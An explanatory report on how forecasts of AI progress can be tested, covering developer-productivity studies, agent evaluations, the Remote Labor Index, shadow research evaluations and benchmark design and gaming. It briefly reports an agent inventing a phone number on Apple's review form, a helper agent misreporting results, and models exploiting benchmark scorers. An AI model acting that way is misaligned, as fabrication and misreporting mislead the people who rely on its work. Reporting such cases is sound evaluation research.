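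METR decided to change the design and described several options. Shorter and better-paid experiments might lead fewer developers to refuse to take part. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would remove any reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. If METR set the tasks itself, developers could not choose which ones to leave out, but the trial would no longer measure their own work.

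### Pull requests, commits and releases

Researchers can study records of developers' output without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

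AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. When they averaged over all the months after adoption, they got increases of 14 to 42 percent, depending on the method. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

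Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects that the company had started since 2022. The increase was 12 percent in older projects, which could be due to chance. This fits the view that the age and size of the projects in METR's first trial contributed to the slowdown, although the company's newer projects also used more modern technology.

The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, but this measure misses many defects.

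In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases, or finished versions, rose by 30 percent. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the 30 percent rise in releases.

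Studies like this can overstate a tool's effect, the opposite of the error in METR's follow-up, because people may adopt a tool just as they become busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Docker may have caused some of that rise by making developers more productive, so 23 percent is a rough upper limit on this kind of error. Even after allowing for an error that large, most of the measured effect of AI remains.

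*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate, based on a search of GitHub for Python functions written by AI. It reports that AI wrote about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent.

### Why output counts and time savings differ

If AI reduces the time per task by a fraction s and nothing else changes, a developer can complete

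$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many tasks in the same hours. An 18 percent reduction in time allows 22 percent more tasks, and doubling the output requires a 50 percent reduction.

In practice other things do change, including how much code a developer writes for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more code per hour of expected task time when they used AI, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). Counting lines of code would have shown a gain, even though the developers were slower with AI. Developers also take on tedious jobs they would have skipped without AI, which add to a count of pull requests even if they are worth little.

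Faster coding doesn't speed up the other steps. Suppose a release takes ten hours of work, four of them spent coding. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the release takes 6.8 hours, and a team can produce 47 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 67 percent more. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that people still have to do some technical steps because AI isn't good at them.

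More app releases don't necessarily mean more use. By April 2026, Apple's App Store was adding about 100,000 new apps a month, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the rise in 2025. Yet new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, either because many were poor or because users had trouble finding them.

Forecasters also need to know whether uplift grows because models improve or because people learn to use them. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Demirer's team found that the effect levelled off under two versions of the underlying model and rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Practice alone would be unlikely to produce such a jump. In a study by He and colleagues, gains grew with use, but the researchers could not separate the two causes because a made-up model release date in August 2025 showed as large an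 effect as the real ones. If better models are the main cause, forecasters who expect further improvement should also expect more uplift. Software releases will probably rise less than commits, though, as long as people do most of the testing and publishing.

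## Whole projects in place of test questions

Coding is only part of producing software, which helps explain why AI raised commits so much more than releases. Some evaluators therefore give an AI agent a whole project, such as publishing an app, making an advertisement for a client or answering a research question, and have people judge the result. CRUX, a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry, calls the most realistic of these tests open-world evaluations. These tests are long tasks, often in live settings, that people assess case by case without automatic scoring.

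### Why automatic scores can be too high or too low

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. A benchmark's scoring program can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for such training. Holding back test questions stops a model from memorising them, but a company can still train on similar tasks, as ARC Prize suspects happened with its puzzles.

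Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website blocks it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or limits how often it can send requests. Testers can't clear such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks, and few can afford a large budget for each one. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. A benchmark of 100 tasks on that scale would cost about $2 million per model.

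Both errors can affect the same benchmark, so a forecaster can't tell from the score alone which way to correct it. CRUX instead runs very few tasks, lets people remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question, and reads the agent's logs closely. This shows what an agent can do under good conditions, but not how often. One success proves that the task is possible, but one failure proves much less, because an agent that succeeds on 30 percent of attempts will usually fail a single attempt.

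What the evaluators say they are measuring also matters. Carlini's compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that, without extra setup, it failed on a standard beginner's program. The project was good evidence that agents can work for a long time towards a well-defined goal, but it did little to show that they can make software people would want to use.

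### One app, from prompt to App Store

For its own first experiment, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The group was more interested in the publishing process than in the code. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in compliance forms and satisfy Apple's reviewers, who may reject the app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, the general harness that ARC Prize also tried. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

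The group's essay on the project, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, reports two dry runs that didn't involve Apple's submission process. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit the app. It then checked the app's status every five minutes until Apple approved it ten days later.

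The run cost about $1,000. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on status checks. The agent checked every five minutes for ten days, making 2,880 checks at about 34 cents each, so hourly checks might have cost around $80 in total. Setting up the agent had taken another $50 and eight hours of people's time.

People had to create the Apple account and approve the final release because Apple's rules require it. The group counted only one avoidable intervention, when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, and the app passed anyway. The sound switch in the finished app doesn't work, and one screenshot in the store listing has formatting errors.

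The agent met the group's criterion for success, which was getting the app published. One run with a deliberately simple app can't establish a success rate, but it shows that an agent could get through a bureaucratic process it didn't control. The group told Apple four weeks before publishing its findings, because spammers could soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

### Freelance projects with known prices

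Testing a forecast about jobs requires a much broader sample of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built one for the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of them past work that the organisers bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, along with the time and price the professional reported (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some cost more than $10,000, and all 240 together were worth about $144,000.

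In one project, a client supplies a photograph of an engagement ring and wants a 3D model of it with a differently cut stone. Another client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The organisers left out physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation.

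Evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Mazeika's team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed at first. Two judges who each accepted 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

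| Results | System | Automation rate | Projects passed | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |

The newest scores, from July, predate GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's initial score of 16.1 percent covered only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent.

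The project counts in the table were calculated from the percentages, which give whole numbers only if the total is 240. Scale Labs says the scores are based on 230 private projects, but they seem to include the ten public ones as well. This could raise the scores a little if models have trained on the public projects. If Fable 5 had passed all ten for that reason, its pass rate on the private projects would be 28 out of 230, or about 12 percent.

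Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation puts the initial best score between about 1 and 5 percent and Fable 5's between about 12 and 21 percent, so the chance selection of projects can't explain the rise. New test conditions may explain part of it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The organisers didn't publish an older model's score under the new conditions, which would have separated the effect of those conditions from that of better models.

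The researchers tested whether a model could replace the human judges by building an automatic judge and adjusting it until it matched the human pass rate on four earlier systems. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the human figure, and gave Opus 4.8 more than twice its human score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do poorly. The automatic judge still ranked the systems in almost the correct order, so it could help with comparisons.

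### What the rise means for forecasts of automated work

The index's rise from about 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent is evidence against a strong version of the view that AI companies mostly improve their models on tasks that a program can score, since no program can yet score these projects reliably. That view would have gained support if the index had stayed near 2.5 percent while models mastered successive coding and mathematics benchmarks. The rise also suggests that people who expected freelance work to stay beyond AI's reach for many years should shorten their forecasts.

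The next results could better distinguish fast forecasts from slow ones. The best score rose by about 13 points in roughly eight months. Another 13 points would bring it to about 29 percent by March 2027. If the odds of success instead grew sevenfold again, as they did between October and July, the score would be about 58 percent. With the same budget and tools, a result near either figure would be evidence for that projection, and a score still below 20 percent would count against both.

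However, a high score would not mean that AI had taken over these occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas professionals also have to find out what a client wants. The client also has to check the result, and at Fable 5's success rate, about five in six deliverables would be unacceptable. If every run used the full $150 budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, far more than the median of $200 paid to a person. The true figure is lower because many runs stop before the limit.

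The all-or-nothing score may also make steady improvement look sudden, because an animation just below professional standard counts the same as an empty folder. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous gains with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. If progress on freelance work is similar, many projects may now be close to the threshold, and the automation rate could climb quickly even if the models improve no faster than before.

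Forecasters can't use METR's time horizon to predict which projects agents will be able to complete first. On the index, success rates did not drop for projects that take people longer, and if anything they rose slightly. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. They can also finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The link METR found between task length and difficulty in software doesn't seem to extend to this wider range of work.

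Forecasts about employment also need data from the labour market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but the study covers what clients pay for, which the index can't measure.

### The companies' figures on AI research

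Forecasts of very fast progress, including *AI 2027*, depend on AI doing AI research, because each generation of models would then help build the next one sooner. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

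OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

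Outsiders can't check either claim without access to the companies' records. Neither claim shows whether the agents could choose a promising approach to an open question, notice that it isn't working and find a better one.

### Two research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

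Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary blind peer review. But a developer can cheaply produce and submit many such papers, then report only the acceptances. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated.

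Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, which they call Personas, was about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers.

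For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could consult three outside reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The team intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable rewrite.

Apart from that bug, the agents handled all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The papers' authors rejected both results:

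| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents' first ideas resembled those in the original papers, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no alarm using the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected that it had inferred a general impossibility from a few failures, which he called "proof by example".

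The AI reviewer found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no invented findings in the final papers. They did find five cases of a helper agent misreporting a result, but the main agents caught all of them.

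The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness to check whether the harness was to blame. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It used real data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data, but it also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. The published reviews by the original authors cover only the two Opus papers, so the team judged this run itself.

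### How much two rejections should count

Before the experiment, 12 collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper the original authors would accept. The median estimate was 30 percent, and the highest was 95 percent. If the outcomes for the two papers are independent, the probability of two rejections is 49 percent under the median estimate and 0.25 percent under the highest, a Bayes factor of almost 200. But the same model produced both papers in the same harness, so they probably share causes of failure. Treating them as a single result reduces the factor to 14. That is still strong evidence against near-certain success, but the rejections barely distinguish a 30 percent forecast from a 10 percent one.

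The agents' success with engineering was the greater surprise. Nine of 11 respondents had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but no agent did. Anyone who forecast slow progress because they expected agents to break down during long projects should therefore revise that forecast.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and one member of its core team had co-written the original TabPFN paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. However, the faults the graders listed are specific, and AI reviewers raised many of them too. Kirgis and colleagues published both reviews. They also released the agent's paper and logs for Personas, whose original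 paper has since come out, so other experts can judge the agent's work on that project themselves. They withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for TabPFN because the original paper was not yet public.

The test has no human baseline. The original research took months, and nobody asked a human team to answer the same questions in six days. More time would probably not have helped the agents, since they left much of their budget unused. A stronger model might have done better. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's best model.

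The rejections are consistent with the companies' claims. OpenAI's "intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction, and the agents were good at such work. METR found that models' designs for new AI evaluations were of no use to its staff, which also suggests that the weakness is in judgement. The results are harder to reconcile with forecasts in which agents soon run research projects alone. However, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up AI research without this ability if much of the progress comes from improving results on measurable targets.

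A trend would be more informative than any single result, but shadow evaluations are hard to repeat. Once a paper is public, an agent with web access can find the answer, so each new round needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. Evaluators could run an older model and a newer one on the same new question, but this would cost up to $3,000 a run and take days of expert time. The Remote Labor Index avoids the need for new questions by keeping its projects fixed and mostly private, though people still have to judge every new system. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers.

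## What the cases teach about designing a test of a forecast

The two rejected papers were strong evidence against near-certain success because people had written down their forecasts beforehand. Few other tests of AI progress had that advantage.

| Test | Claim at issue | What rival forecasts implied | First and latest result | Time to saturation | What the result could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
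| Humanity's Last Exam | models will answer expert-level exam questions | a low first score on both sides | 13.4% to 80.2%, on different question sets | not saturated after 20 months | closed questions staying out of reach |
| ARC-AGI-1 | larger models alone will solve unfamiliar puzzles | a clear rise, or almost none | 0% to 97.5% | more than 5 years | size alone being enough |
| ARC-AGI-3 | models can't learn new games as efficiently as people | a low first score on both sides, then a fast or slow rise | 0.5% to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | 5 months on the more generous harness | such games resisting AI for years |
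| FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI will solve research-level problems soon | some problems unsolved "for decades"; no dated rival forecast | 6.3% to 97.6% | 14 months | decades of resistance |
| USAMO proofs | models can write rigorous proofs | no published probabilities | under 5% to 98% | about a year | the models of March 2025 having this ability |
| METR's time horizon | task length doubles every few months | continued growth, or a plateau | 1 hour to at least 16 hours | about a year | a plateau before 2026 |
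| METR's developer trial | AI makes experienced developers faster | time savings of 24 to 39% on all sides | 19% slower to 18% faster, the latter unreliable | cannot saturate | large savings in that setting in early 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | agents can do freelance projects | little change, or a steady rise | 2.5% to 15.8% | not saturated | no progress on work that programs can't score |
| Shadow evaluations | agents can do open-ended research alone | a 30% chance of acceptance (median) or 95% (highest) | 0 of 2 papers accepted | not saturated | near-certain success |

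### Choosing the outcome and fixing the terms

A test should measure something on which the rival forecasts differ. METR's 80 percent time horizon for the end of 2026 was a good choice, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected 3.4 hours and a model from AI Futures Project implied about 120 hours. A test could also measure research work inside AI companies, where Naam thinks the fast forecasts go wrong.

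A forecast question about "the share of research tasks that agents complete" is too vague if it doesn't specify the mix of tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 percent for communication tasks and 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. If agents received equal numbers of both, they would complete 47 percent. If four in five tasks were communication, the same agents would complete 60 percent.

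A test of a forecast also has to specify which models count. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see an unchanged pace except for one jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the company's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

Forecasters and testers should agree on the threshold, budget and harness before the test. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by as much as 60 points. Even software that testers consider neutral can affect results. When METR replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Chance may explain much of this, since the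 new values lie within the old confidence intervals. But a forecast that Sonnet 4.5 would exceed 150 minutes would have been correct only with Inspect.

People should do the tasks under the same conditions as the models, which gets expensive as tasks get longer. At $100 an hour, three attempts at a 30-hour task would cost $9,000. When METR enlarged its suite, the number of tasks of eight hours or more more than doubled, but the number of those it had timed with people fell by one. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals for models' time horizons by 14 percent.

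Testers should also publish the errors they find in a benchmark, because these can change what scores a forecaster should expect. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88 percent, was about 7 points too high. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, suggest that faulty tests can make scores level off by rejecting correct solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, or 27.6 percent of the set, and found faults in at least 59.4 percent of them. At least 16 percent of the whole set was therefore faulty. A model that fixed every bug, but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required, would score at most about 84 percent. Forecasters who had known this would probably have forecast a lower score.

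### Why a new version breaks a trend

Correcting or enlarging a benchmark can change its scale. Costa compared METR's original time horizons with those from the enlarged suite by fitting

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

to seven models measured on both. If β were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa found a β of 1.206. A doubling on the old scale is then a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, because 2 to the power 1.206 is 2.3. A trend that doubles every 7 months on the old scale doubles every 7/1.206, or 5.8, months on the new scale, with no change in the models.

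The 95 percent interval for β runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.9 to 5.0 months. The change of scale could therefore be negligible or very large. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the estimated slope too small.

METR's figures show the effect for individual models. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025, the time horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new ones, doubling every 4.9 months.

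The trend since 2019 hides this. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined those models' old horizons with new ones for later models. The combined series doubles every 196 days, as the old one did, but this doesn't show that the two scales match. The new estimates bent the line slightly and happened to leave its average slope unchanged.

With only seven shared models, Costa's comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a departure of about 25 percent from β = 1. Detecting a 10 percent departure would take about 31 models, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of ability. METR had old horizons for 33 models but re-estimated only 14, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but none of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR time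 horizon.

Whether a new version stretches the scale can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 for raw percentages but 0.98 for log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on which a rise from 90 to 95 percent equals one from 50 to 68. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options, so Costa uses this pair only to show how much the choice of scale matters.

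A long series from another programme could help reveal a change of this kind, but Costa found little to compare with METR's series. METR's programme supplied 73 percent of the quantitative results in the audit. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was only as diverse as if it had come from 1.85 equally large sources. These numbers describe only a hand-picked sample of 62 AI systems.

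METR changed its suite again in November 2026, so anyone with a forecast in the old units now needs another comparison between versions. Question writers can reduce this problem by naming a version and specifying what happens if the testers retire it.

### Floors and ceilings

A score responds very little to a change in ability when it is close to zero or to the maximum. Suppose all questions on a test are equally difficult and a model's chance of answering one correctly is

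$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and d is the difficulty. If ability rises in equal steps, the expected score changes like this:

| θ − d | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The first step in ability adds 1.6 points to the score and the third adds 38. In general, a score p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of ability, so a test is about 25 times less sensitive when the score is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent. A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, which makes the score rise more gradually, but it still changes little near 0 and 100 percent.

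A score near zero can't show that progress is slow, because ability may be rising quickly without reaching the level of the questions. A score near the maximum shows that ability has passed a certain level but not that progress is fast, because a model just past that level and one far beyond it get almost the same score. A steep rise through the middle isn't evidence of acceleration by itself, since steady improvement produces one too.

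*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends launching a benchmark when frontier models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on it. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggests even harder questions, on which models could become three times better and still score zero. Such questions may keep a benchmark useful for longer, but they are a poor test of a forecast that comes due in a year, because both sides could expect a score of zero throughout.

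A benchmark is more useful when its tasks cover a wide range of difficulty. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks an AI system to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The programs range from simple utilities to ones with about 100,000 lines of code, and the method could extend to tens of millions of lines. Some optimisation tasks have no obvious ceiling. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs, so, as Epoch AI points out, scores can keep rising after they pass the human baseline.

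Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the best models cluster near the top of the scale, from stagnation, where they cluster lower down. Their index of saturation is

$$S = e^{-(\Delta/\mathrm{SE})^2}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of that gap. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high. But the formula depends only on the size of the gap relative to its error, so five models clustered around 2 percent could also get a high value.

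The count also depends on how the researchers calculate the error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so 2,500 questions count as 50. If the best model scores 95 percent on such a test and the fifth-best scores 92, the index is 0.69. If all 2,500 questions counted, it would be almost zero. When Akhtar's team varied this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less certain than the ranking. The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated is also partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error.

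### Grading answers that nobody can fully check

People may eventually be unable to write questions hard enough for the best models, or to grade the answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for that case, called critique-resilient benchmarking. It uses no answer key, and counts an answer as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that a judge confirms. The judge has to check only the alleged errors, and checking one alleged counterexample is much easier than checking a 50-page proof.

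One model writes a question and its answer. A second model may challenge either the question or the answer, and if the judges confirm a flaw, the testers drop the question. Otherwise, the second model submits its own answer, which the first model either accepts or criticises by naming a particular error. The two models can argue for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved vote. If the voting models disagree, people decide whether that one criticism is right. The testers fit the outcomes with the same curve as in the floor example and estimate each question's difficulty from which models failed it.

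Marro and colleagues tried this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. With one question per model in each area, they had 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The experiment took about $2,300 in model use and 90 hours of work by people with advanced degrees. The ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests. They also correctly predicted 92 percent of outcomes on questions left out of the fit, compared with 65 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

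The most interesting result is that GPT-3.5, which was the worst at answering the questions, agreed with the human judges 93 percent of the time when it acted as a judge. This suggests that people, too, could judge specific criticisms of work they couldn't have produced. But the evidence is thin, because the published agreement rates all fit a sample of 61 cases and people could still understand the mathematics in this experiment. The four strongest models also formed a cluster, so much of the correlation with contest scores may come from the large gap between them and the four weaker ones.

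These ratings also measure only the differences between models, so a forecaster would see no change if every model improved equally. To detect that improvement, testers would have to include the same old models in every round, which brings back the difficulty of linking versions. The method also counts an answer as correct if all the critics miss the same error. It only works where a short excerpt can reveal a mistake, which rules out much of the work that forecasts of automated research disagree about, such as choosing a promising research direction.

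### Can benchmarks stay ahead of the models?

Marro and colleagues argue that mathematics benchmarks now saturate faster and take more expertise to build. Models took about three years to pass 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems from 2021, but Grok 3 scored 93.3 percent on the 2025 AIME problems almost as soon as they appeared. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) covered more subjects and found that at least one model family had passed 80 percent on nearly every pre-2025 benchmark in the study.

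Older benchmarks could also be short-lived. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that models surpassed people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months. Some newer benchmarks have lasted longer. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham gave the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, which lasted about two years even though reasoning models arrived during that time. Its makers had paid experts to try one another's questions, so they knew, for instance, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

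Pessimists argue that a good benchmark can cost millions of dollars and be obsolete in a year or two, and the podcast's host put this case to Burnham and Tom Adamczewski. Adamczewski replied that information about AI becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so spending more may be worthwhile. He also guessed, with little confidence, that AI tools double the speed of his work on benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* identifies a constraint that is harder to reduce, which is that difficult questions need authors close to the limits of human ability.

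In cybersecurity, even the material for a test is expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a test around serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran a model. One AI company suggested using its own model to find the flaws instead, which would be cheaper, but the test would then contain only flaws that the company's model could already find.

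Cheap benchmarks that models fail still exist. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40 percent right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Burnham recommends giving up at least one feature of the old format, in which tasks are text-only, short, easy to grade and within the ability of human experts. But forecasters need a task that models can't do yet and on which rival forecasts disagree. The IKEA test has little bearing on whether AI will automate research.

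A benchmark can also become too easy while it is being built. Adamczewski had intended MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of its early tasks before its release. Burnham suggests manually trying a task on a current model before anyone spends months on the software, and publishing a small sample early. He also thinks a benchmark already saturated at release is still worth publishing, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. For work that only people can judge, he proposes small tests every four months or so, even if models fail them all, so that testers have a baseline when the next jump in ability comes.

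## How benchmarks are gamed and how testers respond

Companies advertise high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to raise them even when the model has not improved at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. They can do this in four main ways, each of which can occur without dishonesty.

| Route to a higher score | Without deception | With deception | Would new questions of the same kind expose it? |
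|---|---|---|---|
| test items in the training data | a crawl of the web picks them up by accident | the developer knows and reports the score anyway | yes |
| training on close imitations | the developer wants a model that is good at such tasks | the developer presents the score as proof of general ability | mostly not |
| reporting only the best of many private attempts | the developer compares candidates before a release | the developer hides the other scores or releases a different model | yes, if the gain was luck |
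| exploiting the scorer | the model finds a loophole by itself | the developer knows and counts the results | not if the scorer stays the same |

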